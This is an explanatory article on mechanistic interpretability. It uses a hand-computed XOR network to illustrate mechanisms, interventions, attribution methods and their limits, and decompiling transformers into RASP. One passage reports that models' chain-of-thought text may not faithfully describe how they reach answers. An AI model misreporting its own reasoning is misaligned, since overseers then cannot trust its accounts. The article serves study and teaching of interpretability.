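# Mechanistic explanation in neural networks: conceptual foundations

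## Neural networks, interventions and the idea of a mechanism

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes the parts inside the trained network, what each part does, and how the parts interact causally to produce the network's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that looks for such explanations. It is needed because engineers do not write down the rules by which a language model answers a question or an image model tells a dog from a cat. They choose a general layout and a training procedure, and the procedure then sets millions or billions of numbers automatically. The resulting network often works very well, but its makers often cannot say how. Philosophers of science have spent decades studying what it takes to explain how a complicated system works, mostly with cells and brains in mind, and several of them now apply that work to neural networks.

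### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many small calculations, each done by a neuron. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* discusses three popular choices for this function, including the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and a layer between input and output is a hidden layer.

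Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, a task known as "exclusive or" or XOR. A network without a hidden layer cannot do this, while a single hidden layer is enough, as the course text *Breaking Through* explains. Two hidden neurons, A and B, will do:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = A − 2B

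| x₁, x₂ | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has nine parameters: four input weights of 1, biases of 0 and −1 for the hidden neurons, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. Parameters stay the same once training is over. The values of A and B are activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes one particular input, and they change from row to row of the table. (Real training could arrive at a network like this one, though rarely with such tidy numbers.)

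One can also treat the pair (A, B) as a point on a plane. Some properties of the input correspond to a combination of the two neurons but to neither neuron alone. For example, A − B is 0 in the top row and 1 in the other three, so it indicates whether at least one input is 1. A fixed combination like this defines a direction in the space of activations. Many researchers suspect that large networks represent most of what matters along directions rather than in single neurons, and that these directions overlap, which lets a network represent more of them than it has neurons (superposition).

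A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as "both inputs are 1". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the property and sometimes for the internal thing that carries it, and recommends the philosophers' distinction between the content of a representation and its vehicle. In the small network, the content is "both inputs are 1" and the vehicle is the activation of B. An experiment can determine what a model represents without determining where it does so, or vice versa.

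Transformers, the common type of language model, also contain attention heads. A transformer processes a text as a row of positions, roughly one per word, and the neurons at one position have no direct access to the others. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from that position and the ones before it. If x₁ and x₂ were at neighbouring positions, a head with a weight of ½ on each would produce m = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Later neurons could then compute A = max(0, 2m) and B = max(0, 2m − 1), with the same results as in the table. Despite their name, the head's weights are activations, because the model uses its parameters to compute them anew for each text.

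### Why the parameters are not enough

Anyone who has the nine parameters can compute the output for any input. Likewise, the developers of a model with billions of parameters have the exact value of every parameter and can run the model as often as they like. In what sense, then, do they not know how it works?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, define a system as opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of its "epistemically relevant elements", the robust patterns that underlie its behaviour and bear on what that person wants to know. In the XOR network, those elements are that B rises above zero only when both inputs are 1, and that the output subtracts B with just enough weight to cancel A. Both facts can be derived from the parameters, but nobody can do this by inspection when there are billions of them. The parameter values also contain much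 detail that does not matter. Multiplying B's input weights and bias by ten and shrinking its output weight from −2 to −0.2 changes four of the nine numbers, but leaves B's role and the output on every input the same.

Kästner and Crook's example from practice is CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and a map of the influential parts of the picture would only have highlighted the label. The error became intelligible when researchers discovered neurons inside CLIP that respond to both images and written text, although the model's parameters had been available all along.

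### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

The modern discussion of mechanisms developed around biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities are the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. The paper treats activities as essential because a list of entities and their properties doesn't explain how they produce a change. In a description of the form A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain how each stage leads to the next, and the explanation is incomplete wherever nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for.

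Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its component parts, their operations and their organisation. Their standard example is the heart, whose chambers contract and relax and whose valves stop blood flowing backwards. These operations must be correctly timed for the heart to pump blood. They also worry that describing mechanisms as having a start and a finish makes them sound like assembly lines, when living mechanisms respond continuously to their surroundings. This worry applies less to a single pass through a neural network, which does have a beginning and an end. It applies again when a language model writes a text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

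These definitions differ in wording more than in substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version that most of the field accepts, which says that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, suitably organised, are responsible for that phenomenon. In the small network, the phenomenon is the XOR behaviour, the parts are the neurons, and the activities are adding inputs and replacing negative sums with zero. The neurons are organised so that both hidden neurons read the same inputs and push the output in opposite directions. Swapping the two output weights keeps every part but changes the output to −2 for a single 1 and −3 for two 1s. By contrast, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, rearranging the grains in a heap of sand doesn't change the heap's mass, so the mass is merely a sum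 and has no mechanism in this sense.

Mechanists also set explanations apart from accurate descriptions of behaviour. The gas law gives the amount by which a heated gas expands and leaves open why it does. A table of the four XOR inputs with their outputs is a description of that sort, and quite different insides could lie behind it. For example:

C = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

D = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = C + D

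This network also gives 0, 1, 1, 0. If someone proposed it as the explanation of the original network, it would be what philosophers call a how-possibly model, an arrangement that could produce the behaviour but in this case does not. Behaviour can still distinguish the two networks, because the original outputs 1 on the unusual input (½, ½) and the rival outputs 0. Williams and colleagues make the general point that edge cases and patterns of breakdown are evidence about mechanisms, and they think the field has neglected it by opposing "inner" methods to behavioural ones.

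### Asking what would have happened

A definition of mechanism depends on the idea of a cause, and most work on neural networks follows, knowingly or not, the philosopher James Woodward's account of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes his interventionist theory, on which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of its values. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C, as in a well-run randomised experiment. Explaining E then means being able to work out how E would have differed if its causes had been different. This rules out some well-known bad explanations. For example, taking birth control pills does not explain why a man fails to become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

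Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, gave such explanations a standard form. One states the actual values of some variables X₁ to Xₙ and a generalisation Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), then derives the actual value of Y. The generalisation need not be a law of nature, but it must still hold under at least some interventions that would change Y. Their example is a formula that gives a plant's height from its water and fertiliser, which is useful within limits but fails if someone pours on the whole season's water on the last day. The more such interventions a generalisation holds under, the deeper the explanation. By this standard, the equations for A and B explain the XOR network more deeply than the rule "1 when the inputs differ", because the rule fails at (½, ½) and the equations do not.

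Neural networks suit this theory unusually well because they are easy to intervene on. A researcher can stop a network partway through a calculation, overwrite one number, and let the rest run, whereas a biologist needs years of work to change one thing in a cell without disturbing others. Two forms of this experiment recur throughout the field.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value with zero, its average, or its value on some other input. Setting B to zero in the XOR network changes the output on the input (1, 1) from 0 to 2. The other three outputs stay the same because B was already zero. So the network needs B for the case where both inputs are 1. The choice of replacement value matters. B's average over the four inputs is ¼, and holding B there gives outputs of −½, ½, ½ and 1½. All four are wrong, so a careless reader might conclude that B contributes to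 every case.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input and then runs the rest of the network. On the input (1, 0), the network has A = 1 and B = 0, and it outputs 1. Replacing B with 1, its value on (1, 1), while leaving A alone changes the output to 1 − 2 = −1. This is the expected result if B carries the information that both inputs are 1 and the output subtracts twice B. A theory that gave B a different role would have to account for the −1 in another way. Because the new value comes from a chosen input, the experiment tests a claim about what B carries as well as whether B matters. A drawback is that no ordinary input makes A and B both equal to 1, so the experiment puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

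Some critics object that under interventionism the most detailed description is always the best explanation, because it can be used to answer the most what-if questions. For a neural network, that description is the full list of parameters, which failed to explain the network. Woodward's requirement of relevance does not remove the problem, since changing almost any single weight makes some small difference. To say what is wrong with the list, we need a further requirement, which mechanists do impose, that an explanation should give understanding to a reader with suitable background knowledge.

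### How it works and how it came to work

"Why does the network have a neuron like B?" is ambiguous. In 1984, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which trace a thing's causal history, from constitutive ones, which describe the machinery inside it. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, explaining how children develop the ability to recall past episodes is etiological, and explaining how a brain stores an episode is constitutive.

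The causal history of a neural network is its training. Training usually starts from random parameters, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, and repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. An etiological explanation of B would cite the examples in the training data, the measure of error and the starting values, whereas a constitutive explanation would describe only what B computes now and where the result goes. Neither explanation can replace the other. The two XOR networks above could both result from the same data and procedure with different starting values, so a description of the training that omits those values is not enough to identify which one we have. Ablating B shows what it contributes to the trained network, but not how training produced it. The common remark that a language model does something "because it was trained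 to predict text" is therefore an etiological explanation, even when the person asking wanted to know what happens inside the model.

### Is everything a mechanism, and what is a part?

One complaint against mechanistic theories of explanation is that they risk becoming trivial. The philosopher Michael Silberstein argues that much of what the brain does depends on properties of whole networks and not on localised parts. On this view, mechanists must either give up such cases or stretch "mechanism" to cover any causal system. Hochstein replies in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that localising parts and taking a system to pieces are research methods, and that the parts of a real mechanism need not sit in one place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists things that do not qualify as mechanisms, including correlations, mere spatial arrangements such as a jigsaw puzzle, and mathematical proofs.

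The complaint is partly right about neural networks. Every network is built from causally connected parts, so saying that its behaviour has a mechanism adds almost no information. Naming the parts and describing what each does is more informative, because the description can be false, as the A-and-B account would be for the network with C and D.

The complaint about parts is harder to answer. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) counts neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns all as possible components of a deep network, which leaves open which of them are the parts. Under mutual manipulability, a test Carl Craver proposed in 2007, something inside a system is a component of its mechanism if intervening on it changes the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the behaviour of the whole changes it. B passes this test because setting it to zero alters the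 output on (1, 1), and making the network process (1, 1) instead of (1, 0) raises B from 0 to 1. But changing what the whole does just is changing what its parts do, so critics doubt that the second half of the test describes a separate cause and effect, and many now regard the test as a source of evidence rather than a definition. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich later proposed that a component lies causally between the input and the output. Nearly every neuron in a neural network does, so researchers still have to work out which ones make a difference to the behaviour at hand.

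Even that question can have more than one good answer. The output A − 2B can also be written as (A − B) − B, or "at least one input is 1" minus "both inputs are 1". On this reading, the parts are two directions rather than the two neurons. Suppose we start from the input (1, 1) and switch off "both", so that B drops to 0. If the parts are the neurons, A stays at 2 and the output should be 2. If they are the directions, A − B must stay at 1, so A drops to 1 and the output should be 1. Both predictions hold when the two experiments are run. This does not trouble Williams and colleagues, who doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would choose between candidates by how well each supports understanding, prediction and control for a given purpose.

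## How mechanistic explanation differs from saliency maps and other post-hoc explanation

Many popular methods for explaining a neural network take a trained model and one of its outputs, and score each piece of the input by its influence on that output, without looking for parts inside the network. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, a picture in which the influential pixels stand out. Such explanations are called post-hoc because they come after training and leave the model unchanged. They belong to the field of explainable AI (XAI).

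### Gradients, baselines and surrogates

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. In the XOR network with neurons A and B, when both inputs are 1, raising either one slightly lowers the output by the amount of the increase, so both gradients are −1.

Gradients can miss inputs that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single hidden neuron:

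f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x has no effect. But lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the input matters.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. The score of input number i is

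IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance between them. For f with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

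LIME and SHAP need only the network's outputs. LIME makes many variations of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. This formula, called a local surrogate, approximates the network near that one input, and its coefficients are the scores. At x = 2, if all the variations stay above 1, the fitted line is flat and x scores 0 again. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which economists devised for dividing a shared gain fairly. The calculation starts from baseline values, usually drawn from the training data, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the output, and averages over all possible orders. For f with a baseline of 0, x again scores 1.

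The two methods that agree on f can disagree when there are several inputs. Suppose a lender's score is the smaller of two numbers, income at 1 and credit history at 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients credit income with the whole score, whereas Shapley values credit each input with ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Shapley values split the credit evenly because neither number alone could have raised the score from 0. But an applicant who wants a higher score needs to know that only more income would raise it.

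None of these scores describes the computation. A second network, g(x) = x − ReLU(x − 1), gives the same output as f for every x but computes it differently. f starts from 1 and subtracts any amount by which x falls below 1, while g starts from x and subtracts any amount by which x exceeds 1. At x = 2, setting the hidden neuron to zero changes nothing in f but raises the output of g from 1 to 2. Yet the gradient is 0 for both networks, and integrated gradients return 1 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues intend this result. They require "implementation invariance", meaning that networks with identical outputs must receive identical scores, since credit for an output should not depend on details that don't affect it. That is reasonable when dividing credit among inputs, but scores that meet this requirement cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same outputs. Sundararajan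 and colleagues say that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

### Testing the maps

Researchers had often judged saliency maps by whether they looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model. They replaced the parameters of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back to the input. A map that explains what the model has learned should change as this happens. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout.

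Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several stages, although the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. When the baseline is black, the method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are noise.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. The maps that failed the tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that outlines objects without using any model.

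*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case against guided backpropagation by showing that the results of the parameter test depend on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A method whose maps hardly change in the test on ordinary photographs may therefore still reflect the model on other images. But passing shows only that a map is sensitive to the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

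Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. They considered a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within some range around its present value. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, which here means that if a model merely adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both. For any rule the user might apply to such scores,

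specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting its absence. Each is calculated for the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin achieves ½ on both, and no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A one-dimensional example shows the idea behind the proof. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the functions f from above, x/2, and 2x − 3ReLU(x − 1) all equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give x a score of 1. But at x = 2 the first is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling. In general, one can fix a model's behaviour near the input and change the function elsewhere to produce any desired score. A feature with a score of zero can still affect the output. On (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients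 give both inputs of the XOR network a score of 0, although switching either one off changes the output from 0 to 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were still close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images. Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly, then changing the feature and running the model many times, which is an intervention on the input in Woodward's sense.

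Recent work has also studied explanations with an exact meaning. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) examines sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that fix a prediction whatever the other features are, and contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose change can alter the prediction. On the input (1, 1), the only sufficient reason for the XOR network's answer is the pair of inputs, and either input alone is a contrastive reason. Small sets can be hard to find. The paper shows that for a single prediction the probabilistic version of the task is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. But over a whole fixed dataset, an efficient algorithm can find a set from which no feature can be dropped, even for a neural network. Both kinds of reason still concern only inputs and outputs, so f and g would share all of them.

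### Reasons for one person, or an account of the whole

A person who has been refused a loan usually needs to know what counted against them and what they could change, not how the lender's model works. Kästner and Crook regard methods that supply this as a success of explainable AI, and note that LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. A mechanistic account would take far more money and labour, and might not help the applicant. But because of the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, a lender advising someone on what to change should test the change on the model rather than infer the advice from a SHAP score.

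Attribution can also help researchers find faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the name "charles" pushed a question classifier towards classifying questions as yes-or-no. In a chemistry model, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical attribution scores, and traced this to a flaw in the network's architecture.

Kästner and Crook object to a field relying on such methods alone. They call this a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which each method answers a narrow question in a particular context and the answers remain unconnected. They compare the methods to EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity but cannot reveal its structure. Methods labelled "global", such as a plot of a feature's average effect on the output, cover the whole model but don't show how its parts work together. Kästner and Crook think this knowledge is needed to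 anticipate behaviour in new situations, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. They still want both post-hoc and mechanistic research, and expect each to help the other.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a similar complaint in 2019, writing that explanations of black boxes "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". She argued that a simple explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation of a model that is still needed must be wrong somewhere. For high-stakes decisions, she instead recommended models that are interpretable by design, such as short lists of rules, and argued that they are often just as accurate on well-structured data.

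This is a strong argument for credit scores, where the features already have meanings. It helps less with language models, because nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that even a linear model can be hard to interpret if it has very many features or if the features are strongly correlated.

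### Where mechanistic interpretability begins

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition that would separate mechanistic interpretability from its neighbours. Its explanations must meet four conditions:

- Model-level: they concern the neural network itself, rather than a larger system with prompts, tools and a procedure for choosing words.
- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, rather than to convenient fictions.
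- Causal-mechanistic: they trace a chain of causes from start to finish, without gaps.
- Falsifiable: some possible observation would show them to be wrong.

The table applies these conditions to four common kinds of explanation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. A circuit is a part of the network's computation proposed to produce a behaviour.

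| | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Yes | Partly: the gradient is real, but no internal part is named | No | Only with a claim about what a change would do |
| Probe | Yes | Uncertain: the network may not use the property | No | Yes, on new inputs |
| Chain of thought | No | Uncertain: the text is real, the process it describes may not be | Not by itself | Yes, by editing the text |
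| Circuit | Yes | Yes, if its parts exist as described | Yes, if no step is missing | Yes, by intervening on its parts |

The circuit's entries are qualified with "if" because a diagram of connected components that doesn't explain what each one does would fail the third condition, as a saliency map does. The chain of thought is harder to classify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as a by-product rather than a faithful explanation, citing evidence that models do not reliably report how they reach their answers. But the written words become part of the model's next input, so they can be real causes of the answer even when they misdescribe how the model reached it. An explanation that included them would have to cover the system as well as the network.

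The ontic condition is the hardest to check, because no direct test shows that a proposed feature exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead rely on an argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the results of intervening on them, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. It classifies mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc method within explainable AI, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a third category, alongside post-hoc explanation and interpretability by design. Much of this disagreement is about what "post-hoc" means. Mechanistic research is post-hoc in that it studies models after training,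 but Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term for explanations that fit a model's behaviour without having to match its internals.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research must make a causal claim, while the broad technical sense includes any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense refers to a particular movement that developed separately from the older community of researchers interpreting language models. The broad cultural sense covers the whole field of interpretability. A probe is thus mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not, without further experiments, in the narrow one. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that much of the movement's early work appeared on blogs and forums, and that established researchers accused it of rediscovering their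 methods. Probing is older than the movement but now often counts as one of its techniques, so the label "mechanistic" doesn't reliably indicate what kind of explanation a paper gives.

Mechanistic research also uses gradient attribution, applied to internal components instead of pixels. Circuit researchers often need to know which of thousands of components would change an output under an interchange intervention. Running the network once per component is slow, so they use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. On the input (1, 0), replacing the XOR network's B = 0 with 1 has an estimated effect of 1 × (−2) = −2, which is exact because the output depends linearly on B. Where the dependence is not linear, the estimate can be wrong, as it can for inputs. For f at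 x = 2, the estimated effect of replacing x with 0 is −2 × 0 = 0, but the true effect is −1. Some researchers therefore use integrated gradients here too, and then check the most promising components by replacing their activations.

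## Reverse engineering compared with decompiling a program

Attribution patching can find the components that affect an output, but it doesn't show what they compute. Researchers who want to know this often call their work reverse engineering, by comparison with software. A programmer writes source code in a language people can read, with names for the quantities involved. A compiler turns the code into a binary, a long string of instructions for a processor, and usually discards the names. Decompiling is the attempt to recover readable code from the binary.

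### The analogy and the argument built on it

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah matched the parts of a neural network with those of a running program. The last column of the table applies his comparison to the XOR network with neurons A and B.

| Ordinary program | Neural network | XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters | The nine weights and biases |
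| Processor that runs it | Architecture | Two inputs, two ReLU neurons, one output |
| Contents of memory | Activations | The current values of A and B |
| Variable | Neuron or direction | A, B or A − B |

Olah uses this analogy to draw a conclusion about research priorities. He starts from the "curse of dimensionality", which means that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size. For example, there are about 6 × 10¹⁰⁴ ordered lists of 50 different numbers between 1 and 150, so nobody could go through them all to understand a network that takes them as input. Olah thinks even the set of realistic inputs is far too large, because any object could enter any photograph from any side, though he once worked on the assumption that this set was much smaller. Saliency maps avoid the problem only because they describe a network's behavior near one input.

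Ordinary software, like a neural network, can have too many possible inputs to check one by one, so people who reverse engineer it read the code. The instruction y = x + 5 specifies the output for every value of x. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour on every input, so someone who could read them would not have to check each input.

But y = x + 5 is uninformative until we know what x and y are. A binary has no variable names, and even the boundaries between variables can be unclear. The byte 01000001 might be the number 65, the letter A or eight separate switches, and we can tell which only from the instructions that use it. Similarly, we can make sense of the weight of −2 in the XOR network only if we know that it connects "both inputs are 1" to the output. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide the activations into units that can be understood separately.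 Olah concludes that finding these units is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability, and that modularity helps but matters less.

Olah (2023) gave an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The weights leading into one of its neurons are grids of numbers with no obvious meaning. They make sense once we know that the neuron responds to cars, and that its inputs come from neurons that respond to windows in the upper part of the grid and wheels in the lower part. On this view, the weights are the code, and a label such as "wheel detector" is a variable name. The label can be wrong, so it needs testing. For a group of neurons that detect curves, Olah and his colleagues wrote a replacement circuit by hand, based on their understanding of the original.

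### Where the analogy is weak

The first step of the argument holds for any network of practical interest, though not for one with only four possible inputs. The second is less secure, because a finite description can still be too long to read. Olah himself points out an exception to the third. In a transformer built only from attention heads, researchers can write every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, much as one can describe some functions by their arguments and results. They then don't need to interpret the activations in between.

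A larger difficulty is that a neural network never had source code. People write ordinary software, so at least one readable version of it has existed. Training, as Olah acknowledges, goes directly from an objective to parameters. Someone who decompiles a network therefore has no original to compare the result with, and no guarantee that a readable program exists. They can check the result only against the network's outputs and its responses to interventions.

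Olah answers that there is a lot of room between trivial and impossible. He expects any interesting network to be harder to reverse engineer than the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, and says that nobody gives up on understanding cells because biology is hard. This is a fair reply to people who think the task is impossible because it is difficult, but it doesn't show that networks contain a readable program.

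Networks also lack the human conventions that make software easier to reverse engineer. According to Olah, programs tend to have tidy memory layouts partly because programmers find them easier to think about, and partly because processors handle whole bytes efficiently. Only the second reason has a counterpart in neural networks. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so some variables are easier to store in a single neuron than others. In the XOR network, one ReLU neuron can compute A or B from the inputs, but no single ReLU neuron can compute A − B ("at least one input is 1"). When an architecture favours individual neurons in this way, Olah says it has a privileged basis.

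This pressure is often too weak to give each variable its own neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, and superposition is the leading explanation. In small artificial examples, networks have packed five features into two dimensions, which works because the features rarely occur together. A program doing the same would keep five variables in two memory cells and rely on seldom needing more than one at a time. Olah warned in 2023 that until researchers understand this packing, a network could always have behaviours they do not know about.

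### Compiling programs into transformers, and back

Whether trained networks contain readable programs is an empirical question that can be tested using RASP, a family of programming languages. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP in 2021 so that its basic operations correspond to those of a transformer. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the parameters of a transformer that runs it. Because a Tracr network has known source code, researchers can use it to check whether a decompiler recovers that code correctly. But success on Tracr networks doesn't settle whether trained networks contain readable programs, because Tracr networks are compiled from programs.

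Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with transformers trained in the ordinary way. These were small models in the style of GPT-2, with one to four layers, and each learned a single task. The target language is a dialect called D-RASP. Its programs start from two variables, which record the token (the symbol) at each position and the position itself, and build others with four operations:

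- **Select** gives a score to each pair of positions.
- **Aggregate** turns the scores into attention weights and averages a variable with them.
- **An element-wise operation** applies some function at each position separately.
- **Project** turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and the element-wise operation corresponds to a layer of neurons. The score between positions i and s is q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q and k are variables and A is a table of numbers. If both variables are the token, the score is the entry in A for that pair of tokens.

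The method begins with an exact translation of the transformer. A transformer adds token and position information into one vector, whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Because the attention score is a product of two such sums, it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a select operation with a table whose rows and columns are tokens or positions. Huang and colleagues can therefore label most variables without first searching for meaningful directions, which extends the exception in Olah's argument.

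Layer normalisation gets in the way. This step subtracts the mean from the activations at a position and divides by their spread, so the effect of each variable depends on all the others. The translation therefore assumes that a fixed factor can stand in for the division:

(x − x̄)/√(σ² + ε) · γ + β  →  (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

Here x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations x, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are parameters. The new factor γ′ is the same for every input. Huang and colleagues prove that if the replacement changes nothing, some D-RASP program computes exactly the same outputs as the transformer. The activations at every layer can also be calculated from the program's variables, so the translation matches the internal steps as well.

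Turning parameters into code is not enough to make them readable, because the resulting program can be enormous. It has a separate variable for every path that information can take. In a model with four heads per layer, each head produces a new average of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The layer of neurons then doubles that number if the translation gives each variable its own element-wise operation. The two starting variables become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. The number of select operations grows with the square of the number of variables, so the translation is 56 lines long for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 lines long for a four-layer model.

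Huang and colleagues then look for a small part of the program that is sufficient. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original. A closed gate replaces whatever passed along the connection with a constant, which is a form of ablation. They work in stages so that they never have to write out the full program. Afterwards they try to replace the learned tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as a table that matches identical tokens. Where nothing in the library fits, they simplify the table or inspect what the function does to sample inputs.

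A decompilation counts as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a mismatch if even one prediction in the answer differs. Huang and colleagues say they chose the threshold by common sense. The threshold applies only to outputs, so the simplified program may not match the model's internal steps, even though the original translation matched them exactly.

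### A recovered program

One model learned to continue strings of brackets nested at most four deep. At each position it had to indicate whether an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string could come next. The recovered program, with its variables renamed, has four lines:

1. shares = average of token over all positions so far
2. scores = f(shares)
3. Use the scores directly as the output scores
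4. Allow every symbol with a positive score

Line 1 gives the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the string so far. By trying out f on sample inputs, Huang and colleagues found that it allows an opening bracket when

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start markers

It allows a closing bracket when opening brackets outnumber closing ones, and the end of the string when the two are equal.

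The start marker matters because an average contains no counts. After four opening brackets there are five symbols including the marker, and the condition becomes 4/5 < 4/5, which is false, so the program forbids a fifth opening bracket. After one closing bracket the condition becomes 3/6 < 4/6, which is true, so another opening bracket is allowed. Every string has exactly one start marker, so the rule amounts to "fewer than four brackets are open" for a string of any length.

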